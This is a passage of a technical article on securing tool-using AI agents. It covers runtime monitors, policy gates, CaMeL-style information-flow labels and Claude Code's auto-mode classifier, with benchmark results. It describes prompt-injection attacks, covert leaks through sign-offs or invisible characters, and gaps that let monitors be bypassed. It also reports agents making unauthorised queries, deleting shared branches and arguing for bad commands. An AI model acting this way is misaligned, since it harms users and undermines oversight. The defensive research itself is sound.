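Rules that check an agent's history can also require that something has already happened. In one case study, a coding agent couldn't upload its changes until security scans had covered every recent edit. In another, a group of agents studying drug side effects needed a supervisor's approval before querying a government database. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, because a blocked agent requested approval and tried again. The agents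 reached the correct answer in all 15 trials with or without enforcement.

FORGE's guarantee holds only if it intercepts every action and the facts in its record are accurate. If somebody has mistakenly classified the payroll file as public, `HasSecret` never becomes true and the rule allows the leak.

### What a monitor of past events can enforce

Some policies are beyond any monitor of this kind, whatever language its rules are in. Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), analysed monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor sees only one run and only the part that has already happened. Schneider proved that it can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

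- Each run can be judged on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions safety properties. Roughly, they require that some definite bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program reads a file, and any later attempt to send a message makes it stop the program.

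A rule that the office assistant must eventually deliver a summary is not a safety property, because at every moment the assistant might still deliver it. A monitor can't enforce the rule by stopping the assistant, since that would not produce a summary. Adding a five o'clock deadline makes the rule a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it, because the deadline will pass even if the monitor stops the program. Later theorists showed that monitors able to insert or suppress actions can enforce somewhat more, but to insert a good summary, a monitor would have to write it.

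Secrecy fails the first condition. Suppose the assistant has read the salaries and signs its mail to the supplier "Kind regards" if the director earns more than a certain amount and "Best wishes" if not. Each mail looks harmless on its own. Detecting the leak requires comparing this run with one in which the salary was different, and the monitor has access only to this run. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no outside mail after reading the payroll file. Schneider notes that a stricter policy may also forbid harmless runs, which is why this rule blocks the "thank you" mail.

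### From a written policy to working rules

Many companies have their rules written in ordinary prose, and a language model can translate them into rules that a program can enforce. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measures the errors in such translations. Its system splits a policy into clauses and has a model translate them five times, using a fixed vocabulary of conditions. A program then checks each proposed rule against the list of tools and their arguments, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps those that a majority of the five attempts produced. The finished rules run as a gate in front of the tools, without a model. The gate relies only on real tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that "the user has approved this" has no effect.

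The model proposed 79 rules for an airline's customer service and 53 for a retailer's. Of these, 36.7% of the airline rules and 13.2% of the retail rules named real tools but could not work as written. One clause required the agent to authenticate the customer first, and the model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two tools that perform it. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight. Others checked an argument that the tool didn't have. After repairs, the vote and the removal of duplicates, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained. A more capable model made some of the same mistakes, and one of its rules would have blocked every call to all 14 airline tools.

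Other rules are workable but wrong. For example, a telecom company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that did the opposite, forbidding payment requests while a bill was overdue. To find such errors, NOMOS tests its rules on recordings of tasks that an unguarded agent completed successfully. This rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those recordings.

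Replaying successful tasks reveals rules that block too much, but not rules that are missing. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the written policy has a rule and that every rule follows from a requirement. The form of a rule also matters when information is missing. "Allow only if the recipient is known" blocks the call, whereas "block if the recipient is unknown" may let it through. NOMOS had this problem on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where a blocking rule never took effect because it checked a field that the tool didn't have. Attacks got through in 15 of 105 cases. After a repair, none did, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished dropped from 57.1% to 14.3%.

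In customer service, NOMOS improved compliance at less cost. Yu, Kim and Choi gave an agent running on Google's open-weight Gemma the company's written policy in its prompt, then compared its behaviour with and without the gate. They counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules:

| Domain | Calls that changed data and broke the policy, no gate | With NOMOS | Tasks finished, no gate | With NOMOS |
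|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Neither change in finished tasks is statistically significant, but the chance of succeeding three times out of three on the airline tasks did rise significantly, from 23.0% to 37.0%. The size of the improvement in compliance depends on how the policy is read. If a single "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes, the airline violation rate without the gate is 36.8% instead of 66.3%. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes with the gate, because the gate refused 226 attempts. Of the 40 violations that remained in retail, 21 fell under two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule.

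### Rules that are too broad

A rule can be enforced exactly as written and still allow too much. Yu, Kim and Choi ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using Gemma as both the agent and the policy writer. Attacks succeeded in 5.6% of cases, compared with 46.5% with no defence. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks involved two requests, one to pay a bill "like last month" and one to pay a bill stored in a file. Neither request named the account to pay, so a policy based on the request couldn't restrict the recipient and allowed payment to the attacker's account.

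The remedy is to add fixed rules that apply to every task. Progent supports these and gives them priority over the task's own policy. NOMOS used a rule that allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before, and it refused every payment to the attacker. But it also refused the legitimate payment for the bill in the file, because that account number appeared nowhere else. Without attacks, the agent finished 79.2% of banking tasks with no guardrail, 70.8% with NOMOS and 62.5% with Progent. There were only 16 different tasks, so the difference between the two guardrails could be due to chance. Yu, Kim and Choi also wrote the banking policy themselves and revised it after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks, which gave NOMOS an advantage.

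Users can make a policy too broad as well, for instance by choosing "always allow" to avoid further questions.

### When the check and the action differ

The office's rule 3 compares one field, `recipients`, with the user's address. If the mail tool also had a field for blind copies, an email that passed the rule could still reach a stranger. Similarly, a gate that compared folder names would have missed most of the harmful calls in Leong's deletion tests, because those calls covered the protected folder without naming it. The monitor should therefore work out everything a call would affect, such as the full list of recipients or files, and the tool should receive exactly the call that the monitor checked.

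An agent can also act through a route that the monitor doesn't cover. FORGE monitors tool calls and ordinary web requests, but not network connections that the agent's code opens directly. Schneider had warned that a rule against sending messages works only if the developer has identified every way to send one. The most reliable place to enforce such a rule is where all the routes meet, such as the mail server or the edge of the network.

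Even a correct check can be out of date by the time the action runs. Suppose a manager approves a mail to a supplier's contact list, and before the assistant sends it, somebody adds a journalist to the list or withdraws the assistant's permission. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, proposes a remedy that works in three steps:

1. At approval, the software creates a code from the exact action, the permissions and policy version that justified it, and a random number. A secret key prevents anyone else from producing a valid code.
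2. Just before execution, the software computes the code again from the action and the permissions as they stand then.
3. If the codes match and nobody has used this one before, the action runs and the code expires. Otherwise the software withholds the action.

Shu tested this on 10,302 actions proposed by agents on AgentDojo. After approval, another program changed the circumstances, which made 4,403 of the actions invalid. A check only at approval let all 4,403 through because the changes came later. A code based only on the action let through 60.5% of them, and one based only on the permissions let through 39.0%. The full code stopped every invalid action and allowed all 5,899 valid ones.

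That perfect score shows only that the software detects the kinds of change it was built to record. It let through 25% of a set of attacks from another research project, CONTINUITY. Many of those that got through exploited conditions that its code does not include. CONTINUITY's own defence stopped every attack in the set, but its developers had also designed the test. A developer who uses such a code has to decide in advance which conditions an approval depends on.

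A tool's description can change too. Descriptions are part of the model's input, and many tools come from outside suppliers. A supplier, or somebody who has broken into its systems, could rewrite a description so that it works like a planted instruction. Uppala excludes this threat and leaves it to protections for the tool registry. One such protection is to store a copy of each description when a person reviews it, and to switch the tool off if the supplier's version no longer matches. The rules on calls apply whatever a description contains, so the office assistant still couldn't mail a stranger. But a supplier can also change what its tool does without changing the description, so that an approved call does something new. Comparing descriptions won't reveal that, and the office can only limit what data the tool receives.

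### Harmful use of a permitted tool

In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates source code) that had permission to write to the system's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output. One user, who had no right to change the billing file, gave its name as the destination, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It used its own authority to carry out someone else's request, and the system checked only whether the compiler had permission.

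An agent that reads hostile documents is in the same position. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, NOMOS blocked every payment to the attacker's account. In 8 of 288 cases, however, the agent made the payment demanded in the planted text, and the money went to someone the user had paid before. The rule allowed that recipient, so the gate let the payment through.

The classic remedy is to judge each request by the rights of whoever made it. That would have worked in Hardy's case, because the system could identify which user had supplied the file name. It is harder with an agent, because its model processes the user's request and the supplier's document together and produces a single call. A monitor that checks only the tool and its arguments can't determine whether the call carries out the user's request or an instruction in the supplier's document.

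Palumbo and colleagues use rules that check whether the user requested an action's effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source. Adding these rules to a prompt that repeats the user's request cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent finished from 83.7% to 62.5%. With a much simpler filter, in which a model picks the tools that the user's request seems to need, 3.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent finished 73.4% of tasks. The simple filter may be the better choice for an office whose assistant handles nothing more sensitive than meeting notes.

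None of these rules can prevent some harmful uses, because the tool call is the one the user wanted. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that leads a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product over other valid ones. They also exclude attacks on what the agent writes. If the supplier's document leads the assistant to leave a price increase out of its summary, rule 3 still matches and the user receives the mail.

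## Fixed plans and labels that track where data came from

Suppose the user asks the office assistant to send the company's price list to the contact named in the supplier's document. The assistant has to read the document to find the address, and a sentence planted there can give a stranger's address instead. Because the user asked for an email to an outside address taken from that document, the call to `send_mail` looks right even when the email goes to the wrong person.

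Developers can make an agent decide which tools it will call before it reads any text from outsiders, so that the text can't add a call. They can also label every value with where it came from and who may receive it, and check the labels whenever a tool call uses the value. FORGE has to treat everything the model writes as depending on everything it has read. Labels on individual values can be more exact, but only if the model that chooses the calls never reads the outside text.

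### Deciding what to do before reading

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard. They therefore give up on arbitrary tasks and describe six restricted arrangements:

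- Action selector. The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might only be able to fetch an order link or open the password page.
- Plan-then-execute. The model fixes its list of calls first, and the results can only fill in gaps. If the user wants today's schedule sent to a manager, text planted in the calendar can change the body of the mail but can't add another call.
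- Map-reduce. A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. A hostile document can only get itself misclassified.
- Dual model. A planning model has the tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools, and its answers go into variables that the planner can pass on without seeing them.
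- Code-then-execute. The planning model writes a complete program, which can call tools and quarantined models.
- Context minimisation. The software deletes the user's prompt once it has turned it into a query, so nothing in the prompt can influence how the model presents the results.

A fixed list of calls can still allow harm if the calls are flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that has committed to using only a file search and a move command. Planted text could still get it to search for sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

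### CaMeL on the office assistant

CaMeL, from the 2025 Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, combines a program written in advance with labels on every value. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it as a break from two and a half years of alarmingly little progress. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, describes CaMeL's parts as a planning model, a quarantined model without tools, and an interpreter that runs the program and makes the tool calls.

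For the price list, the planning model sees the user's request but not the document. It might write:

```
doc     = read_file("supplier_offer.pdf")
contact = ask_quarantined("Find the contact's address", doc)
prices  = read_file("price_list.pdf")
send_mail(to=contact, attachment=prices)
```

The interpreter then runs the program one line at a time:

1. It reads the supplier's document and labels the contents with their source, the supplier, and their permitted readers.
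2. It gives the document to the quarantined model, which returns an address. The address keeps the supplier's document as its source. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models CaMeL in a small formal language, shows the same thing happening to a recipient extracted from an email.
3. It reads the price list and labels it as a company file that only staff may read.
4. Before sending, it passes the proposed call, the arguments and their labels to a policy, which is a short Python function that answers "allow" or "deny".

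Suppose the office's policy allows an email only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. The contact isn't on the staff, so the policy denies the call. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can then block the action or ask the user to confirm it. It would do the same for the genuine contact, because the label shows only that the address came from the supplier's document, not whether it is correct. If the office had labelled the price list as public, the email would go out without confirmation, but a stranger who received it would learn nothing secret.

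The assistant's usual task of emailing a summary to its user needs no confirmation, because the user is allowed to read the document and the recipient comes from the request. The planted sentence may still cause the quarantined model to write "now send the payroll file" instead of a summary. But the interpreter stores those words as the value of a variable and never treats them as a command, so at worst the user receives a strange email.

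### How labels combine

When software makes a new value out of two others, the new value needs a label too. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the standard rules. Here *z* is any value derived from *x* and *y*:

```
writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)
readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

When a result is computed from two inputs, anyone who could have influenced either input could have influenced the result, and only people allowed to read both inputs may read it. In the simplest version, each value is labeled trusted or untrusted, and a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is.

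Suppose the user and the payroll office may read the salaries, while the user and the supplier may read the supplier's document. If a quarantined model receives both and drafts a reply, only the user may read the draft, so the policy blocks emailing it to the supplier. This protects against an attack that fixed plans don't stop. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a planted instruction could make the quarantined model hide sensitive data in a reply, for example in invisible characters. Even a careful user might approve such an email, but the policy would still block it because the label doesn't depend on what the text looks like.

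### What CaMeL guarantees

In CaMeL, text in a document can't add a call that the program doesn't contain, and a call runs only if the policy allows it given the labels on its arguments. But the program can include conditions, such as "if the document mentions a deadline, create a reminder", so a sentence planted in the document can affect which of the program's steps run.

The bound holds for every document, however an attacker words it, but only under certain assumptions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists the user, the planning model and the tools as trusted in systems of this kind. The labels also have to be correct, the policy has to match what the office wants, and every tool call has to go through the interpreter.

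The interpreter also has to work correctly. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), CaMeL accepts only a restricted form of Python, without user-defined functions, so that its interpreter can track values through the whole program. *The LLMbda Calculus* proves a theorem about how information can flow between labelled values in its own formal language. The theorem supports the design but doesn't prove that CaMeL's software is free of errors. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) listed proofs that a computer can check as future work.

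### Planning one step at a time

Writing the whole program in advance is awkward when the agent needs to see one result before choosing its next step. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES for such tasks. Its planning model chooses one tool call at a time and can see results that are as trusted as the conversation so far. When a tool returns less trusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

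The model can pass the variable to a tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or inspect it. If it inspects untrusted text, the conversation becomes untrusted, and FIDES restricts later tool calls. The developer writes the policies, and ordinary software enforces them before each call. One policy allows consequential actions only when the decision to act came from a trusted conversation. Another allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

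Suppose the user asks the assistant to create a calendar entry if any of three emails requests a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. If the planning model reads a yes, it has the quarantined model extract the details into a variable for the calendar tool. A single yes or no can't contain a planted instruction, so a developer might let the answer influence the next call even though it is untrusted. A hostile email can still put a false meeting in the calendar.

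### Measuring the cost with AgentDojo

Most evaluations of these designs use AgentDojo. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulated an office workspace, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank, and wrote 97 tasks for agents to do in them. They then paired each task with every attacker's goal in the same setting:

| Setting | User tasks | Attackers' goals | Security cases |
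|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In a security case, the benchmark plants an instruction in an email, file or web page that the agent will read during its task. A program then checks the simulated mailboxes and accounts to see whether the agent finished the task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the planted text might fool it too. In 2024, the models they tested solved fewer than 66% of the tasks without any attack, and attacks succeeded in under 25% of cases against the best agents. Adding a detector cut the attack success rate to 8%. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 cases in the current benchmark.

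Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o against AgentDojo's most effective fixed attack. After they removed cases that they considered misjudged, 152 attacks had succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. The ordinary agent also had no successful attacks once it tracked labels and obeyed the policies, but it finished far fewer tasks. With no attack, the agents finished these shares of the tasks:

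| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies enforced | FIDES, policies enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the loss in every area except travel, where the policies allowed most actions anyway and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

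The labels in this test were better than an office could expect. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so no attack could come through a field wrongly marked as trusted. An office has to work out which of its files, calendars and address books outsiders can write to, without knowing where the next attack will come from.

### When the agent's own model writes the safeguards

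CaMeL's planning model writes the program that the interpreter runs, and other defences also depend on something the agent's model writes. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested four such defences with 15 open-weight models, 13 of which have 12 billion parameters or fewer. The model writes a policy for the task in Progent, a graph of planned tool calls in IPIGuard, a planned sequence with a checklist of arguments in DRIFT, and a program in CaMeL. The researchers also tested their own defence, CapLite, which does not need the model to write anything of this kind.

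Each defence faced 929 attacks per model, or 13,935 in all:

| Defence | Tasks finished, no attack | Tasks finished under attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
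| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

Attacks got past Progent on 14 of the 15 models, IPIGuard on 13 and DRIFT on 11. When a model writes a rule that is too permissive, the software enforces it as written. Larger models didn't solve the problem. Within the Qwen3 family, attacks against Progent succeeded 3.0% of the time with the smallest model and 14.2% with the largest.

When CaMeL failed, it was usually by not producing a working program, which is safer than a breach. Seventeen of its 20 breaches were on a single model, but on eight models more than 15% of its runs ended without a working program. With IBM's Granite-4.2-8B the figure was 68%, because the model returned no code at all, so CaMeL on that model would be secure but would get very little work done.

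CapLite uses fixed software instead of the model to decide what is allowed. The software sorts tools into those that read and those that change something, based on the verbs in their names and descriptions. The model must plan every change before it reads any tool result, and it can't add one later. Before each change, the software checks that every recipient, amount, account or object exactly matches a value in the user's request. A request that mentions 100 doesn't authorise a payment of 1. In the price list example, the request contains no address, so CapLite would ask the user to confirm the one from the document.

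Both restrictions are needed. On eight of the models, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded when the planner could add changes after reading, because some attackers' goals used only values the user had mentioned. When Xu and colleagues removed the final check, 106 succeeded.

No attacks succeeded against CapLite, which follows from how it works, provided that its software has classified the tools correctly. But CapLite finished fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. In 43% of its failures without an attack, the plan was wrong or lacked a necessary change. Unlike CaMeL's programs, CapLite's plans can't repeat a step for each item in a list or choose between steps. The two stronger Gemma models in the test, which write working programs fairly reliably, finished 12 to 14 percentage points more tasks under attack with CaMeL than with CapLite.

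### Checking effects just before the call

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) decides whether to allow a tool call just before the tool runs, when the software has access to both the exact call and the data that led to it. It checks the recorded path of the data for any route from secret or untrusted material to a dangerous effect. It also checks the call's effects against what the user's request authorises. Fixed software determines what the request authorises, and the developer describes what each tool can do.

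On AgentDojo, Li and colleagues report the following results, each for the most successful kind of attack:

| Model | No defence: attacks / tasks finished | CaMeL: attacks / tasks finished | PACE: attacks / tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% / 62.6% | 0.3% / 35.1% | 0.0% / 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 75.7% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 5.1% / 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100.0% / 73.8% | 36.1% / 57.0% | 8.1% / 72.1% |

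PACE loses very little useful work here, but these figures come from a version without the full guarantee. The guaranteed version requires every call to pass both checks, whereas the tested version can run a call that fails the path check if the user's request authorises its effects. The tested version can also repair some calls without checking them again. An adaptive attacker with up to 50 attempts per case succeeded on 21 of 30 goals against an undefended agent and on none against the tested version. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against the tested version could still be as high as 11.4%.

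The 36.1% success rate for attacks on CaMeL is hard to reconcile with the 0.14% that Xu and colleagues found. The two teams used different models and attacks, but an interpreter enforces CaMeL's policy, so the results should depend much less on the model than this gap suggests. It seems more likely that the teams set CaMeL up differently or defined a successful attack differently. Each team was also comparing CaMeL with its own rival system, so neither result is a safe basis for ranking CaMeL against the newer designs.

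The designs differ in who sets the limits and what the software tracks:

| Design | Who decides what is allowed | What the software tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | The planning model, before it reads outside text | The list of planned calls |
| CaMeL | The planning model writes the program and the developer writes the policies | The source and permitted readers of every value |
| FIDES | The developer, with a policy for each tool | Labels on each value and on the conversation |
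| PACE | Fixed software, from the user's request and the developer's tool descriptions | The path of data to each call, and the call's effects |
| CapLite | Fixed software, from tool descriptions and the user's request | Whether the request contains each recipient, amount and object |

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

If the user writes "do whatever Alice's email asks", the agent can't plan its tool calls before reading the email. Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as depending on data in this way, 16 of them in banking and Slack. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, behavior that FIDES's policies are meant to prevent.

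Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that an email assistant rarely needs to let outside text choose its actions, so a sufficiently flexible plan works for most requests. This is plausible for summaries and calendar entries, but it fits AgentDyn's tasks badly because they can include helpful instructions from third parties. In Li and colleagues' tests, CaMeL finished 0% to 3.8% of those tasks, depending on the model, while the undefended agents finished 63% to 75%.

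Restricted answers, like the yes or no in the calendar example, make some of these tasks possible again. Costa and colleagues left that feature out of the version they tested because few AgentDojo tasks needed it, so their results don't show how well it works.

### False content in a permitted call

Plans and labels don't help when the supplier's document makes the assistant omit a price increase from its summary, because every call still follows the plan and every label is correct. Costa and colleagues describe the same weakness using an email that contains an instruction to write an empty summary. A developer could require the body of each email the assistant sends to come from trusted sources, but then the assistant could never email a summary of an outsider's document.

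CapLite's guarantee also doesn't cover the agent's answer to its user. In twenty of AgentDojo's cases, the attacker's only goal is to get a particular sentence into that answer, and Xu and colleagues excluded these cases from their attack success rates. In the case they describe, the undefended agent and CapLite both repeated the attacker's sentence from a review. CaMeL didn't, because its planning model never read the review. CaMeL would have had less of an advantage if the user had asked for a summary of the reviews, because its quarantined model would then have written the answer.

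Giving each document to a separate copy of the model limits the damage. A dishonest supplier can then distort the summary of its own offer but not the summaries of its competitors' offers. A manipulated summary can still mislead people, and it can carry planted instructions to a colleague's assistant if the user forwards it.

### Leaks through indirect signals

Suppose the user tells the assistant to mail the supplier only if the payroll file shows that the company can afford the offer. The mail contains nothing from the payroll file, yet the supplier learns something about the company's finances from whether the mail arrives. Costa and colleagues prove that their labels can stop direct flows of secret data into a call, but not leaks through the choice of calls. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that a program's running time can depend on confidential values, and suggests borrowing cryptographers'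 methods for keeping running times constant.

A stronger guarantee would prevent secrets from influencing anything outsiders can see. Costa and colleagues consider that too restrictive, because after any call that might read a secret, the agent could make almost no call that an outsider might notice. They point out that web browsers accept the same compromise. The compromise is reasonable if the agent only occasionally leaks a yes-or-no answer, but twenty such answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, which is enough to reveal a salary.

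### Labels that spread

Each time an agent combines values, the result takes on all their restrictions. After a few steps, the agent may hold only untrusted data that only the user is allowed to read, and the policies then block most of its actions. In the FIDES tests, this reduced the share of Slack tasks that the ordinary agent finished from 93.3% to 20.0%.

Li and colleagues saw the same effect when they tested the parts of PACE separately on a smaller set of cases. Tracking the path of data alone stopped every AgentDojo attack but cut the share of tasks finished from 76.8% to 13.6%. Checking effects against the user's request also stopped every attack, and the agent still finished 64.6% of tasks. This helps explain why the tested version of PACE lets an authorised effect override a suspicious path.

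Hiding outside text in variables slows the spread of the untrusted label. Labeling the parts of an email separately also helps, since the sender's address may be trustworthy when the body is not. Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, can remove a restriction by asking the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data before the planning model reads it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. Prudentia also receives the policies and can take them into account when planning. On AgentDojo, it finished up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help. But endorsing an email makes everything in it trusted, including any planted instruction the user overlooked.

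FORGE also tracks what may have influenced each call, but it records links between whole events and checks them against user-defined rules. Palumbo and colleagues report that it was about as secure on AgentDojo as label-based systems and let agents finish substantially more tasks.

### Mistakes in the request and the plan

All these designs treat the user's request as trustworthy. If the user pastes in website text that contains a planted instruction, the planning model receives it as part of the request. CapLite would even accept an attacker's address in that text as one the user supplied. Context minimisation can keep such text out of later steps, but it can't help if the first step is already harmful. These designs also don't protect a user who types the wrong address, unless the recipient isn't among the data's permitted readers.

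The planning model can also make a bad plan without any attacker. It might misread the request, or decide that the quickest way to open a locked folder is to use a colleague's access token. A check for untrusted influence doesn't catch this, because the idea came from the model and not from an outsider's text. Costa and colleagues describe a banking task in which the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It saw a large payment, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. The policy allowed the change because the agent had read only trusted fields.

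## Approval by a person or by a second model

In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a programmer asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and copies of it can exist on both the programmer's machine and a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Data labels wouldn't have caught this, because no outsider had influenced the agent. The command was authorised only if the user had meant the shared copies as well as the local ones.

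### Permissions that depend on intent

A fixed rule against all deletions on the server would also stop the agent from helping a user who did want the shared copies deleted. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) presents a benchmark for this problem and sets each scenario in four contexts with different authorisation.

Developers already write many rules of this kind in CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude Code reads. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimated what share of the security rules in such files Claude Code's built-in permission controls could enforce. An automatic classifier put the share at 16.6% overall and 6.9% for the 290 rules about authorisation or approval. The paper describes the 16.6% as too high because the classifier counted a match whenever a permission rule could block a command or file that the instruction mentioned, even if it couldn't express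 the whole condition. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on a file's contents, which permission patterns don't inspect.

Somebody or something therefore has to interpret the request. The usual choices are the user and a second language model.

### Asking the user

In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness holds a command or file change until the user approves it. In the branch example, the approval prompt would show the deletion command. The user is best placed to know what the request meant, and a careful user might notice a colleague's branch in the command.

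The difficulty with approval by a person is that the prompts are frequent. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless and an attentive user would approve those too. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't accept everything. Some of those rejections may have been unrelated to safety, since a user can also reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job.

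Many users arrange to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands to run without a prompt. Anthropic estimates that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules such as "allow everything that starts with `python`". Such a rule is nearly as broad as allowing every command, because Python can run any program the agent writes. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

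*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users of Codex, the company's coding agent, allowed every command beginning with "python". A developer who relies on human approval has to account for these users as well as those who read each prompt.

### How auto mode handles a command

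Claude Code's auto mode avoids most of these prompts by sorting each tool call into one of three groups:

1. Calls that match an allow rule run immediately. Anthropic's own list covers tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and users can add narrow rules. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review. Reviewing them would slow down routine coding, and programmers can inspect and reverse them with version control, which stores earlier versions of each file.
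3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. In March, the classifier was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 with instructions to approve or block.

Users can still set absolute limits. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a rule that denies a call blocks it in every mode.

The command to delete the branches is a shell command, so it reaches the classifier. In the first stage, the classifier outputs a single token that means "block" or "allow", and it is instructed to block when in doubt. Most commands pass this stage. If the first stage flags the deletion, the classifier reads the same material again in a second stage and reasons in writing before it decides.

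Under its instructions, the classifier first compares the command with more than twenty block rules, such as those against irreversible loss and against changing shared resources. It then looks for an exception, and finally checks whether the user authorised this particular action. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Since the user never mentioned the server, the classifier should block the deletion.

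The harness returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. The agent might delete only the local copies or ask the user what they meant. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode hands the decision to the user, or ends the run if no user is available.

Anthropic adjusts the rules over time. In March, the defaults blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch, but according to Anthropic's later documentation, auto mode allows pushes to any branch of the repository the user is working in.

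### What the classifier can and can't see

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes everything else the agent wrote, because an agent trying to finish its task may argue persuasively for a bad command, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it earlier.

It also removes the tool results, where hostile text enters. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent obeys. The classifier doesn't receive the file, so the file's text can't affect its decision. It evaluates only the attempt to send the passwords, which the user didn't ask for. A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning to the agent's input.

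Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs to the classifier. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it performed worse on a set of real overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

This protection leaves the classifier without some relevant facts. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. It also can't check who owns the job. By August, Anthropic had given the classifier some facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The harness can look these up, so the classifier doesn't depend on the agent's account of them.

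### The March 2026 error rates

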